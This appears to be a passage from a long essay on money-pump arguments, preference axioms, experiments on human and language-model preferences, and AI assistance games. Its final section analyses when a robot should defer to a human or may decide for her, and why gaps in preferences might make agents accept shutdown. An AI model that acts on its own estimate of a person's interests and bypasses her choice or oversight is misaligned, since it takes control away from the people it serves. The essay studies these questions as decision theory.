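The method relies on a dominance principle. An agent prefers one gamble to another if its outcome is at least as good in every event and better in some event with positive probability. The first ticket is better than the second on a roll of 1 or 2, with 9 grams against 7, and she can't taste the difference on any other roll, so she prefers the first ticket. Similarly, she prefers the second to the third because of rolls of 5 or 6, and the third to the first because of rolls of 3 or 4. Her preferences over the tickets form a cycle, even though her preferences over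 the cups don't. The same construction works for a broken chain, where she prefers a to b and b to c but is indifferent between a and c.

In *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, Mongin (2012) calls this the most interesting attempt so far to extend money pumps beyond cycles. But he points out that it depends on what the agent believes. If the coffee drinker thinks a roll of 3 or 4 is impossible, the third ticket has no advantage over the first, and the cycle breaks. Gustafsson's later statement of the argument therefore requires every event to have a positive probability, which is the case if she trusts the die.

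A fair die creates a further problem because all three tickets then give her a one-in-three chance of each cup. If she cares only about her chances, she has no reason to prefer any ticket, and she can reply that the dominance principle is wrong for people with thresholds. Compared with the second ticket, the first gains two grams on one pair of rolls and loses one gram on each of the other two pairs. Under the principle, the gain counts because she can taste it, but the losses don't because she can't. An exploiter could load the die slightly to make the chances differ, but that wouldn't make the principle any more convincing.

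Neither method needs completeness, and together they support what Gustafsson calls Strong Acyclicity. Under this condition, if an agent holds x₁ at least as good as x₂, x₂ at least as good as x₃, and so on to xₙ, she doesn't strictly prefer xₙ to x₁. The coffee drinker violates it if she judges neighbouring cups equally good. The graduate, who has gaps between law and music, doesn't violate it, because she never judges the musical career at least as good as a legal one, or the reverse, so no chain connects them.

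The lottery method doesn't apply to her for the same reason. Dominance requires one ticket to be at least as good as the other on every roll, and neither ticket is if some roll leads to two options she can't compare. Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, therefore argues that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational preferences can be incomplete.

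### When someone else chooses for the agent

In the broken chain, the agent prefers a to b and b to c but, for some unspecified reason, has no preference between a and c. An exploiter could get her to trade a for c, then charge her a cent to swap c for b and another cent to swap b for a. She prefers to make the last two trades, but it is doubtful that she would make the first, since she has no reason to.

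Abram Demski, a researcher in AI safety, allows this trade in his "generalized Dutch book" proof that strict preference is transitive. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to whoever accepts them all. In Demski's version, the bookmaker may choose for the agent wherever she has no preference, so he can give her c, and she then makes the remaining trades because she prefers what each one offers. But if she keeps what she has whenever she has no preference, as Wentworth's committee does, she never accepts c and the money pump fails. The proof therefore shows that she would lose money to someone who controlled her choices between unranked options, which is weaker than showing that she would lose it by acting on her own preferences.

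The bookmaker can also exploit an agent who violates negative transitivity. If she prefers x to y but prefers neither x to z nor z to y, the bookmaker can move her from x to z and then from z to y. She objects to neither step, but she ends up with something worse than she had. If her preferences satisfy both asymmetry and negative transitivity, the bookmaker can only move her to options she ranks at least as high as the one she has. So an agent is safe from this bookmaker exactly when her preferences form a weak order.

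This is also the basic pump against gaps. The graduate holds the legal career with the $1,000 raise, A+. She might trade it for the musical career, B, and then trade B for the legal career without the raise, A. She would then have given up $1,000 a year for nothing. But she doesn't have to make either trade, and if she stops at B, the exploiter has only swapped one job for another. Gustafsson calls such pumps "non-forcing" and doubts that they would make good exploitation schemes.

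The graduate can be exploited because her gap survives a raise. The person with no view about Cork, Ayr and Bruges has gaps too, but if any improvement to one holiday makes her prefer it to the others, nobody can use those gaps to lead her to a worse one. More generally, Gustafsson points out that if an agent's preferences satisfy every axiom of expected utility, replacing all her indifference with gaps makes her no easier to exploit. He therefore stipulates that a gap survives some small worsening of one of the options. With that stipulation, the argument for completeness applies only to gaps that violate negative transitivity.

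### Gustafsson's argument for precaution

To turn the non-forcing pump into a forcing one, Gustafsson first argues, in four steps, that the graduate shouldn't have made the first trade.

1. Going from A+ to B and then to A is irrational, because she pays for something she could have kept.
2. If a series of choices is irrational, and her beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
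3. The second choice, between B and A, isn't irrational. She prefers neither, and A+ is no longer available. So the first choice is irrational.
4. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent does afterwards. So leaving A+ is irrational even if she would have stopped at B.

The resulting rule of precaution is that an agent shouldn't pass up an option for a later choice between a worse version of it and a third option, unless she would prefer the third option to the worse version. Following this rule protects the graduate from the two-step pump, but Gustafsson then builds another pump that exploits her because she follows it.

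Suppose she holds a legal job with a $2,000 raise and has no preference between any legal job and any musical job in the table. Her new employer will make at most four offers and stop when she accepts one.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law with a $1,000 raise | Offer 2 |
| 2 | Law with no raise | Offer 3 |
| 3 | Music with a $1,000 grant | Offer 4 |
| 4 | Music with no grant | Law with a $2,000 raise |

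She might accept or refuse the fourth offer. Refusing the third could therefore leave her with music and no grant, which is worse than music with a grant, and it can't lead to anything she prefers to music with a grant. By the rule of precaution, she would accept the third offer. At the second offer, then, she is choosing between law with no raise and music with a grant, and she might take either. Refusing the first could leave her in law with no raise, and it can't lead to anything she prefers to law with a $1,000 raise. She accepts the first offer and gives up $1,000 a year, although she could have kept the full raise by refusing all four offers.

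The pump also works only if her gaps are symmetrical, meaning that if her gap survives a cut in the legal salary, it also survives some cut in what the musical career offers. Gustafsson thinks that this follows from the difficulty of comparing the careers, since a small change to either should not be enough to create a preference.

A similar pump works against the broken chain. The agent holds a, and the exploiter offers her a minus a cent, then b, then a slightly improved version of c, and finally plain c. She might accept plain c, so as a precaution she would take the improved version first. But she prefers b to the improved version, and a minus a cent to b, so she pays the cent at the first offer. Gustafsson presents this pump for an agent who is indifferent between a and c. The precautionary step requires only that she doesn't prefer a to c, so the pump also works if she has a gap between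 them.

The precaution rule is much harder to accept than the reasoning about cycles. The graduate can refuse the first three offers and then keep her job without ever preferring to do something else. Under the rule, she would have to pay $1,000 a year for protection against a later choice that is entirely up to her. The professor's position is different because he knows he would prefer to swap a for c when the time came.

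Gustafsson considers an agent who is certain that she will settle such choices safely. He replies that his four steps assume nothing about what she expects to do. The only way he sees to avoid his conclusion is to say that rationality requires her to follow a plan she has made until she prefers not to, even if she doesn't prefer to stick to it. He concedes that his argument for completeness would fail if there were such a requirement, but he rejects the requirement because he can't see what would be wrong with departing from the plan. The graduate's reason for avoiding music with no grant was that she could have music with one, which is no longer possible if she reaches the fourth offer.

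### Remembering what one has turned down

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on the design of artificial agents, proposes a policy called the Caprice Rule that would protect the graduate. Under it, she never chooses an option if she has already turned down one she strictly prefers. If she swaps A+ for B, she may keep B or go back to A+, but not take A, because she has turned down A+ and prefers it to A.

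The rule also blocks the four offers. If she reaches the last one, she has turned down music with a grant, so she may not take music without one, and she keeps her $2,000 raise. At the second offer, she may not take law with no raise, because she has already refused law with $1,000. She knows at the start that refusing will leave her with either law and $2,000 or music and a grant. Neither is worse than law with $1,000, and law with $2,000 is better. Precaution now gives her a reason to refuse the first offer, so the pump fails by Gustafsson's own standard.

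*There are no coherence theorems* applies this reply more broadly. Writers on AI often claim that theorems show that an agent who doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes follow a dominated plan, which leaves her worse off than another available plan. According to the essay, the theorems they cite don't show this. Some connect axioms with a utility function and don't involve dominated plans. Dutch book arguments do involve them, but constrain only an agent's degrees of belief, and an agent who meets those constraints can still have incomplete or intransitive preferences. The claim about preferences therefore rests on money pumps, which require assumptions about how agents choose, such as that they don't follow a policy like Thornley's.

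Sami Petersen has given a formal result on how agents with incomplete preferences can be invulnerable to money pumps. A short argument shows why this is possible for a finite series of offers that involves no chance. The agent lists every outcome she could reach, picks one to which she prefers none of the others, and follows a plan that leads to it. Such an outcome always exists if her preferences have no cycle. She can't end up with something worse than she could have had, because she prefers no other reachable outcome to the one she picked. She also never has to act against a preference, because the set of outcomes she can reach only shrinks as the series goes on. Maximal choice satisfies alpha, so she still prefers none of the remaining outcomes to the one she picked.

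The argument covers lotteries if her preferences satisfy Independence. If she preferred to leave her plan after a coin toss, then by Independence she would have preferred, before the toss, a plan that included the change, so her original plan would not have been unbeaten. The argument doesn't assume completeness, negative transitivity, or even transitive strict preference, so even an agent with a broken chain can keep a.

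The professor, by contrast, can make no such plan, because for every outcome he could reach, there is another he could reach and would prefer. For the same reason, remembering past offers may not protect him. The objection in the online discussion *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* is fair against the two-step pump, but the professor can remember every offer the dean has ever made him and still pay $20 at the first of the three offers.

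The drawback of these policies is that they make choices depend on history. An agent offered A or B may take either if she has made no earlier choice, but must take B if she has already turned down A+. Decision-Tree Separability forbids this difference, because A+ is unavailable in both cases. Gustafsson would say that she is letting a sunk cost guide her. But in the usual examples of sunk costs, people give up something they want because of a past decision, as when someone who would rather stay home goes to a bad play because she has already bought the ticket. The graduate has no preference between A and B, so she gives up nothing she prefers when she lets her past choice decide between them.

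The agent could instead include the history in the options, treating "A after turning down A+" as a different outcome from "A". One participant in the discussion about memory thinks this stretches the theory too far if the options become whole histories of the world, because nobody knows how their actions will affect the distant future or what choices they will have then.

Someone who watched the graduate face a single series of offers might not notice that her preferences are incomplete. If she follows her plan, she ends up with an outcome that comes first in some complete ranking compatible with her preferences, as though she had drawn that ranking at random before the first offer and then maximised it. But she might follow a different ranking in the next series. Even within one series, the Caprice Rule still lets her go back and forth between A+ and B, so it does not give her a preference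 between them.

The rule may not protect her if the offers come as a surprise. Suppose she swaps A+ for B, then loses the musical job and has to choose between A and an even worse legal job. Both are worse than A+, which she turned down. This isn't a money pump, because she didn't know what was coming, and such bad luck can also hurt agents with complete preferences.

### Contracts between members of a committee

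Preferential gaps might leave an agent worse off even if nobody can exploit them. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with gaps can gain by making contracts that complete their preferences. They start from the committee model, in which each utility function belongs to a member who can veto trades. The graduate's two utility functions, u and v, illustrate how a contract would help. Law scores 10 under u and 4 under v, music scores 4 under u and 10 under v, and the office job scores 6 under both.

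Suppose she has the office job, and a coin toss will decide whether she gets an offer from the law firm or from the music school. If the members keep their vetoes, v's owner blocks law and u's owner blocks music, so she stays in the office, which is worth 6 to each. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each can expect 7, so both should make the agreement. She then behaves as if she preferred either career to the office job.

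A contract can also help when the odds are uneven. Suppose the chance of an offer is only 10 per cent from the law firm and 90 per cent from the music school. Accepting every offer would give u's owner an expected 4.6, less than the office job's 6. But the members could agree to always accept law and to accept music with a probability of one in nine. On average, law then adds 0.4 to u and subtracts 0.2 from v, while music subtracts 0.2 from u and adds 0.4 to v, so each member gains 0.2. The committee acts as if it were maximising the single function (2u + v)/3, which gives law 8 and both of the other jobs 6. An agent with that function always takes law and is indifferent to how often she takes music.

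Thornley, who hopes that gaps can make artificial agents easier to shut down, answers that agents can avoid dominated plans without such contracts by following the Caprice Rule. The rule lets them keep any number of gaps, and an agent with many gaps may behave quite differently from one that maximises expected utility.

That answers the charge of exploitability, but the graduate in the office still passes up a prospect that both of her utility functions rate higher. How far this counts against gaps depends on her preferences over lotteries. She gains from the contract only if she prefers an even chance of law or music to the office job, although she prefers neither career to it. Anyone who accepts Lederman's principle of Negative Dominance will deny that she should have this preference, and without it she has no reason to sign. The contract also depends on which offers she expects. If she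 expects one only from the law firm, v's owner has nothing to gain and keeps the veto.

She also doesn't have to change her preferences to get the benefit. She can plan to accept whichever offer comes, and carry out the plan because she never prefers to do otherwise. After the toss, she still has no preference between law and the office job. Wentworth and Lorell give a reason to expect that such an agent will often act as if her preferences were complete, at least towards trades she foresees, but they don't show that her preferences will become complete or that they ought to.

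### Which axiom each pump supports

The arguments need more premises as we go from asymmetry towards negative transitivity. In the table, the arguments in every row after the first also assume that the agent will pay something for what she prefers.

| Violation | What the exploiter relies on | Condition supported |
|---|---|---|
| Preferring x to y and y to x | The agent pays for each option she prefers | Asymmetry |
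| Cycle of strict preference | She keeps her preferences, knows the offers, and considers only what she can still reach | Acyclicity |
| Broken chain | As for a cycle, and also that small charges break ties, that she accepts dominance for lotteries, or that she takes precautions against her own unsettled choices | Transitive strict preference |
| Lone preference with a tie | The same as for a broken chain | Negative transitivity, for agents without gaps |
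| Lone preference with a gap | As for a cycle, and also precaution and gaps that survive small changes on both sides | Negative transitivity in general |

Demski assumes that someone else may choose for the agent when she has no preference. This premise would support every condition in the table, but it is also the one an agent can most easily make false, by keeping what she has or by remembering what she turned down.

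Gustafsson reports that Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura claim Strong Acyclicity is exactly what an agent needs to avoid money pumps. He disagrees because of his pump against gaps. Their view is well supported if an agent may choose between unranked options by sticking to a plan. She might then not even need Strong Acyclicity, since a coffee drinker who is never moved by a single cent can plan to keep her 9-gram cup. If an agent may plan this way, the risk of exploitation gives her a strong reason to avoid cycles but no reason to satisfy negative transitivity.

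## What experiments on people and language models show

A single choice is weak evidence about preference, because people who face the same pair of options again often choose differently. Experimenters therefore repeat each question many times and use a rule to infer preferences from how often each option is chosen. The axioms a person seems to satisfy depend partly on that rule, as with the coffee drinker's random errors.

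### From frequencies to preferences

One strict rule is that an agent prefers x to y only if she always takes x over y. Baldassi, Maccheroni and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision Processes*, apply it to an agent who compares options in pairs, each time deciding whether to swap the option she has for a new one. Let p(x | y) be the probability that she accepts x when she has y. They assume that she is certain to accept x in place of y exactly when she is certain to refuse y in place of x. They call her choice probabilities transitive if, for any three options,

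p(y | x) · p(z | y) · p(x | z) = p(z | x) · p(y | z) · p(x | y).

The left side is the probability that she swaps x for y, y for z and z for x. The right side is the probability that she goes round the same loop the other way.

If her probabilities are transitive in this sense, the "always" rule gives a strict preference that satisfies both axioms. Asymmetry follows from the assumption about certainty. For negative transitivity, suppose she always takes x over y. Then p(y | x) is 0, so the left side is 0 and the right side must be too. Since p(x | y) is 1, either p(z | x) is 0, which means she always takes x over z, or p(y | z) is 0, which means she always takes z over y.

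Baldassi and colleagues describe the condition as a requirement that only noise can make a person's choices intransitive, but it excludes the coffee drinker. Suppose she always takes 9 grams of sugar over 7, and tosses a coin when two cups differ by one gram. She then makes all three swaps, 9 for 8, 8 for 7 and 7 for 9, a quarter of the time, and never completes the cycle in reverse. The equation therefore fails, even though her strict preferences are transitive and her other choices are random. So the result doesn't give an independent reason to expect negative transitivity, because the equation already rules out the preferences that violate it.

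The rule is also hard to apply. Someone who takes x over y 95 per cent of the time has only a 36 per cent chance of taking it 20 times in a row. Someone who makes occasional mistakes in every comparison has no strict preferences under this rule, so she trivially satisfies both axioms.

### Tversky's gambles

The best-known experiment on intransitive preference, which the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969, used majorities instead. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes its design and reanalyses its data. Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most prone to intransitive choices. He used five gambles, in which a better chance of winning came with a smaller prize. Each subject saw each of the ten pairs 20 times and had to pick one gamble every time. Other gambles were shown in between to make earlier answers hard to remember.

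In 2007 dollars, the gambles ran from a 7/24 chance of $28 to an 11/24 chance of $22.40, with each step raising the chance by 1/24 and lowering the prize by $1.40. Suppose a subject ignores a difference of 1/24 in the chance of winning but not a difference of 4/24. She prefers the larger prize in every neighbouring pair, but prefers the last gamble to the first, so her preferences form a cycle.

Tversky tested weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that a subject who takes x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, also takes x over z at least half the time. If a subject prefers whichever option she takes more than half the time, this condition is negative transitivity. In a forced choice, taking x over y at least half the time means that y is not preferred to x, so the condition requires "is not preferred to" to be transitive. Some subjects' choices violated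 it, and Tversky concluded that people can have intransitive preferences.

The statistics behind this conclusion were faulty. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data with the correct distribution and found only one significant violation. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the correction. A Bayesian reanalysis in 2005 favoured Tversky's conclusion, but it didn't include the kind of model that Regenwetter and colleagues defend.

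They also object to using majorities. In their example, a supervisor meets a student three times a week, each time at whichever of three venues is nearest to where she has just taught. Her classroom changes from day to day, so her ranking of the venues does too.

| Day | Nearest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
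| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

If the student offers her two venues at a time, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. Her preferences on any given day are transitive, but her majority preferences form a cycle, like those of the person who decided by a majority of three criteria.

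Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test a different hypothesis, that on each occasion a person has some ranking without ties, which may vary between occasions. Let P(x, y) be how often she takes x over y. She must rank x above y and y above z on at least P(x, y) + P(y, z) − 1 of the occasions, and on all of these she ranks x above z. So

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

The supervisor passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who takes x over y and y over z 90 per cent of the time each, but x over z only 70 per cent of the time, satisfies weak stochastic transitivity but fails this test. With up to five options, any frequencies that satisfy all these inequalities could come from varying rankings.

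Six of Tversky's eight subjects broke at least one inequality, but only one did so by more than chance could explain. Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. One set updated Tversky's gambles, another had five cash gambles with equal average winnings, and the third had five gambles for prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Only two of the 54 sets of answers violated the inequalities significantly, and both came from the same student. A simulation suggested that the test would detect about 77 per cent of randomly chosen alternatives, so it isn't very likely that the test missed widespread violations.

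*Risky decision making* lists other failed attempts to reproduce Tversky's pattern. Early replications had supported him, according to Ranyard and Taylor in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*. The question is still open. Analyses that use response times to separate preferences from noise have found signs of real intransitivity in other data. In one of the studies that Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed, four of 12 birds violated the inequalities.

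Passing the test doesn't prove that someone's preferences are transitive, either. If she had a cycle of preferences half the time and the reverse cycle the other half, she would choose each option in every pair half the time, and all the inequalities would hold.

### What forced choices leave out

Tversky's subjects had to choose one option from each pair. As *Extracting preference relations from data* notes, forced choice makes the observed relation asymmetric and complete by construction. When every pair has a preference, negative transitivity and transitivity are the same condition, so any violation of negative transitivity in one round of forced answers is also a cycle.

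Repeated answers contain more information than single ones. Suppose a subject always takes an option she prefers and tosses a fair coin when she has no preference. We can then work out what results each class of preferences over three options would produce with unlimited data.

| Class | Weak stochastic transitivity | Inequalities | Equation for loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak order | Holds | Hold | Holds |
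| Lone preference | Fails | Hold | Fails |
| Broken chain | Fails | Fail | Fails |
| Cycle | Fails | Fail | Fails |

The inequalities fail when strict preference isn't transitive, but they hold for the coffee drinker and the graduate, who violate only negative transitivity. The results of Regenwetter and colleagues therefore support transitive strict preference but provide almost no evidence about negative transitivity. Their subjects could have had gaps between many of the gambles.

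Weak stochastic transitivity fails for lone preferences, but only because some choice frequencies are exactly one half. Someone who decides between two options by flipping a fair coin 20 times will usually pick one slightly more often than the other. About a quarter of the time, the results of the coffee drinker's two coin-flip comparisons would form a cycle with her one real preference, and an experimenter might take this as evidence that her strict preferences are cyclic.

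### Letting people say "neither"

Experimenters can avoid the problem by allowing a third answer. Regenwetter and Davis-Stober modeled such answers by assuming that a person has some weak order on each occasion. In *Behavioral variability of choices versus structural inconsistency of preferences* (2012), they conclude that people behave consistently with this restrictive model, and recommend that researchers work on theories consistent with weak orders instead of new intransitive ones.

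This is better evidence for negative transitivity, because the coffee drinker would fail the test if she answered consistently. Whenever she prefers 9 grams to 7, under a weak order she can be indifferent between 8 grams and at most one of them. If she always prefers 9 to 7, her rates of answering "neither" to 9 against 8 and to 8 against 7 can't total more than 100 per cent. But she would pass if she answered "neither" to each pair half the time and otherwise chose the sweeter cup, so the model can also fit people with thresholds who don't report them reliably.

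A rival model uses lexicographic semiorders, in which a person compares options on one attribute and turns to another only if the difference on the first is too small to matter. Despite the name, these aren't semiorders, because they can produce the cycle that Tversky was looking for. *Individual differences in the algebraic structure of preferences* (Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro, 2015) compares the two models on answers that include "neither". The title suggests, reasonably, that no single model may be right for everyone.

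*Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research* comes closer to counting violations directly. In this study, 94 students compared motives in pairs and could call two of them equally important. Three motives then allow 27 patterns of answers, of which the study counts 13 as transitive. These are the 13 weak orders, so what the study calls transitivity is negative transitivity. Its violations include cycles, single preferences with the other two pairs tied, and chains in which A is preferred to B and B to C but A and C are tied. About 60 per cent of the students had no violations, and the average violation rate was 4 per cent, compared with 52 per cent if all the patterns were equally likely.

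That result supports the axiom, but the instructions told students to answer "equally important" only if the motives were equal and they really couldn't decide. This discouraged the answer that a violation requires. Students with a gap between two motives also had no separate way to report it, so they had to call the motives equal or pick one.

### Paying not to choose

An experimenter can separate a gap in preference from indifference by charging people to delay a choice. Someone who finds two options equally good has no reason to pay, since she loses nothing by taking either, but someone who can't rank them may think the delay is worth the money.

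*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2006 experiment in which Danan and Ziegelmeyer used this idea. Subjects could commit to a lottery, commit to an amount of cash, or wait a week before choosing between them. Committing to either earned a small bonus. An indifferent subject would commit, since either option with the bonus is better than what she would get by waiting. Danan and Ziegelmeyer therefore interpreted a choice to wait as a sign of a gap in the subject's preferences. The bonus is a sweetening, so the experiment is close to the small-improvement argument. However, a subject might also wait because she expects to learn something about what she wants.

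Costa-Gomes and colleagues asked students to choose among five headsets with similar prices but different features. Each student saw all 26 possible menus of two or more headsets. One group had to choose from every menu. The other group could answer "I'm not choosing now", which would cost 50 pence or £1 if a random draw later selected that student and that menu to count for real. Changing an earlier choice cost more, £4 or £6. After exclusions, there were 128 students in the first group and 154 in the second.

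About a third of the people who were allowed to defer did so at least once, and those who did deferred on nearly half the menus. The group allowed to defer was also more consistent when choosing, with 71 per cent never reversing a choice, compared with 57 per cent of those who had to choose. But people who make fewer choices have fewer opportunities to contradict themselves, so Costa-Gomes and colleagues subtract the share of random choosers who would also have been consistent. That reduces the difference from 14 percentage points to about 4.

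A questionnaire about indecisiveness provides better evidence that gaps cause some of the inconsistency. Among the least decisive third of students, 47 per cent of those who had to choose were consistent, compared with 78 per cent of those who could defer. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 70 and 72 per cent. We would expect this if forcing people to choose turns some of their gaps into apparent contradictions, as with the shopper and her baskets of rice and oil.

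Deferral alone can't identify incomplete preferences, as Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge. In the first experiment, students who deferred could try the headsets before making a final choice, so some may have been paying for information. Another 58 students, whom the researchers excluded, deferred at least once when only one headset was on offer and they had nothing to compare. In the second experiment, students couldn't try the headsets, but the share who deferred was not significantly different, which counts against the idea that students deferred mainly to get information.

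Even if every deferral showed a gap, the share of students who deferred wouldn't be the share who violated negative transitivity. A student who deferred on every menu would satisfy both axioms, like the person with no view about Cork, Ayr and Bruges. A violation requires a student to choose x over y but defer on x and z and on z and y. The experiment includes every pair, so its data could show this pattern, but the consistency measures that Costa-Gomes and colleagues report don't count it.

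Experiments in which one option stays fixed while another steadily improves are better suited to this. Cettolin and Riedl (2019) asked people to choose between a lottery with known odds and a bet with unknown odds on the same two amounts of money, or to let a random device choose. In a series of such choices, half of the participants let the device choose more than once.

The lotteries offer the same amounts, so they can differ only in their odds, and everyone presumably prefers better odds. Negative transitivity then allows a person to lack a preference at no more than one set of odds, as with the shopper's equal baskets, so people who randomised more than once seem to violate the axiom. But some people may simply like to randomise. In a follow-up experiment, about a third of those who randomised repeatedly were always willing to pay a little to do so, which suggests that they preferred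 the mixture, while half were never willing to pay. If the same proportions hold in the first experiment, about a quarter of its subjects behaved as though they lacked preferences in a way that violates the axiom.

Other researchers ask people directly whether they are sure of their preferences. Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015) had subjects compare a lottery with a list of increasing cash amounts and say whether they were sure they preferred the lottery, sure they preferred the cash, or unsure. Being unsure about two different amounts again violates negative transitivity, since more cash is better. But as Costa-Gomes and colleagues point out, subjects had no financial reason to report truthfully which amounts they were unsure about.

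### Language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied forced choice to 23 large language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". They showed each model pairs of these, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". For most experiments they asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the outcomes. An algorithm chose which pairs to ask about, because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs.

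They then fitted a random utility model like the earlier one for the coffee drinker's errors, except that each outcome has its own variance. Majority preferences in such a model always form a weak order, so the test is how well it fits the answers. It fitted the answers of larger language models better, and the rate of cycles in groups of three outcomes fell below 1 per cent for the largest, compared with the 25 per cent that random answers would give.

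This low rate is also evidence about negative transitivity. If a model firmly prefers one outcome to another and splits evenly between a third outcome and each of them, its sampled answers form a cycle a quarter of the time. A cycle rate below 1 per cent therefore allows this pattern in fewer than 4 per cent of the groups. But the list of outcomes is varied and includes easy choices, such as between a kayak and an asteroid strike, so a low average could hide many violations among the hard comparisons. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current ones.

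Mazeika and colleagues measure completeness by how confidently a model chooses, but by their definition an agent can be indifferent between two outcomes and still have complete preferences. An even split between the choices lowers the confidence score whether the model is indifferent or doesn't rank the outcomes at all, and the prompt includes no option for reporting either.

Language models often give the same letter whichever order the two outcomes appear in. When OpenAI's GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as indifference and record a 50–50 split. In support, they show that averaging over the two orders makes the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out answers. When they changed the sum of money, GPT-4o chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000, in both orders.

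This shows that the model's answers depend on the outcomes, but not that it is indifferent. A model with a gap from, say, $2,000 to $6,000 would give the same answers. Testing a small improvement would be more informative. If the model preferred $3,100 to $3,000 but still answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,100 and the car, its preferences would violate negative transitivity.

So forced answers can reveal a gap if the experimenter asks about small improvements. To test for a threshold, the experimenter could improve both sides, as with the graduate's two careers, by also offering the car with a full tank instead of an empty one. The answers still wouldn't show whether the model had no ranking of money against cars, or had one that didn't show up in its answers to this prompt.

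## Artificial agents with incomplete preferences

An artificial agent that learns what people want from their choices needs some way to tell a preferential gap from a mistake. Some researchers also want to give agents preferential gaps of their own, so that the agents don't resist being shut down.

### Learning from a person's choices

Benavoli and colleagues model the learning problem as an assistance game between a human and a robot, building on work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The robot's only aim is to maximise the human's utility, which it doesn't know. The human sends the robot a record of her preferences, which it uses to estimate her utility. It then proposes a change to the status quo. It can make the change, do nothing, or defer to her, in which case she either allows the change or switches the robot off.

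Suppose the robot handles complaints for a shop, and thinks an immediate refund is equally likely to be 10 better or 6 worse than the status quo. Paying the refund has an expected gain of 2. Deferring to a person who never makes mistakes has an expected gain of 5, because she will allow the refund only if it is an improvement. If the person instead makes the wrong choice 10 per cent of the time, the expected gain from deferring is 4.2. At 40 per cent, it is only 1.8, which is less than 2, so the robot should pay the refund without asking.

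If the robot is certain that the refund is better by 2, deferring to someone who never makes mistakes is also worth 2, but deferring to anyone else is worth less. Benavoli and colleagues prove, for normally distributed errors, that an uncertain robot should always defer to a human who makes no errors, and that a robot certain of the human's utility should never defer to one who makes some. In their simulation of 1,000 humans, each of whom sent 30 error-prone preferences, a robot that relied on a single best estimate of the human's utility never deferred.

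These results assume that the human has one utility function. Apart from her errors, her preferences are then asymmetric and negatively transitive.

### When the person has gaps

Suppose the robot is helping the graduate, who has to pick a winner from each pair of careers. Law scores 10 under u and 4 under v, music scores 4 and 10, and law with the raise scores 11 and 5. Benavoli and colleagues assume that someone forced to choose uses a weighted average of her utility functions, with weights that vary from one choice to the next. Let the weight on u average one half, with a standard deviation of 0.1. She then picks law over music half the time. She picks law with the raise over music whenever the weight on u is above 5/12, which is about 80 per cent of the time, and she always picks law with the raise over law without it.

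In general, she takes x over y with probability of about Φ(m / (τd)), where m is x's advantage under the average weights, τ is the standard deviation of the weight, and d is the gap between x's advantage under u and its advantage under v. When she chooses between law with the raise (x) and music (y), m is 1 and d is 12.

If the robot records each answer as a strict preference, she will seem to prefer law to music and music to law, which violates asymmetry. If it ranks the careers by her majority choices, it will put law with the raise first and the other two equal second. This ranking is a weak order, so it no longer shows the gap in her preferences. Benavoli and colleagues show that to the robot she looks like someone with a single utility function who makes errors. A robot that was certain of this function would never defer to her. It would treat as mistakes the 20 per cent of choices in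 which she takes music over law with the raise, and it would accept the law firm's offer for her.

Developers often train language models on records of this kind. People pick the better of two answers, and a reward model learns to predict their picks. Benavoli and colleagues call this procedure "flawed from the start". The records contain only a winner for each pair, so they don't show whether someone had a clear preference, found the answers equally good, or couldn't compare them.

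Repeating the questions would recover some of the lost information. Under the average weights, law with the raise scores 1 higher than both law and music, but the graduate chooses it over law 100 per cent of the time and over music only 80 per cent of the time. A single utility function with the same random error for every pair can't produce both figures. A learner that assumes uniform error will miss this evidence no matter how many times it repeats the questions.

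The alternative is to let people choose both options and to learn several utility functions from their answers. In one simulation, Benavoli and colleagues used 100 choices among 60 options to recover two utility functions, as far as they can be inferred from choices. Learning from larger menus also requires assuming a choice rule. The office job, which scores 6 under both functions, is maximal on a menu with law and music, but it can't be chosen under a rule that allows only options that are best under at least one function.

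Benavoli and colleagues claim that allowing incomplete preferences restores their earlier result. They argue that if the human makes no errors, deferring to her is never dominated, meaning that no other action is better under every utility function. They assume that she keeps the status quo unless the proposal is better under every utility function.

The claim doesn't hold in general. Suppose the graduate has the office job, and the robot proposes a career that it thinks is equally likely to score 10 under u and 4 under v, or the reverse. She would refuse in either case, so deferring leaves her with 6 under both functions. If the robot accepted for her, the expected value would be 7 under both, so deferring is dominated. The proof applies the argument for one utility function to each function separately. That would be valid if her choice always gave her the better option under each function,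 which is impossible when the functions disagree.

The same thing can happen with the model's normal distributions. If the proposal's advantages under the two functions are independent, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, acting gains 1 on average under each function, while deferring gains about 0.91. So a robot that knows about the gaps in the graduate's preferences understands her better, but may still have a reason to decide for her.

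### Thornley's shutdown theorems

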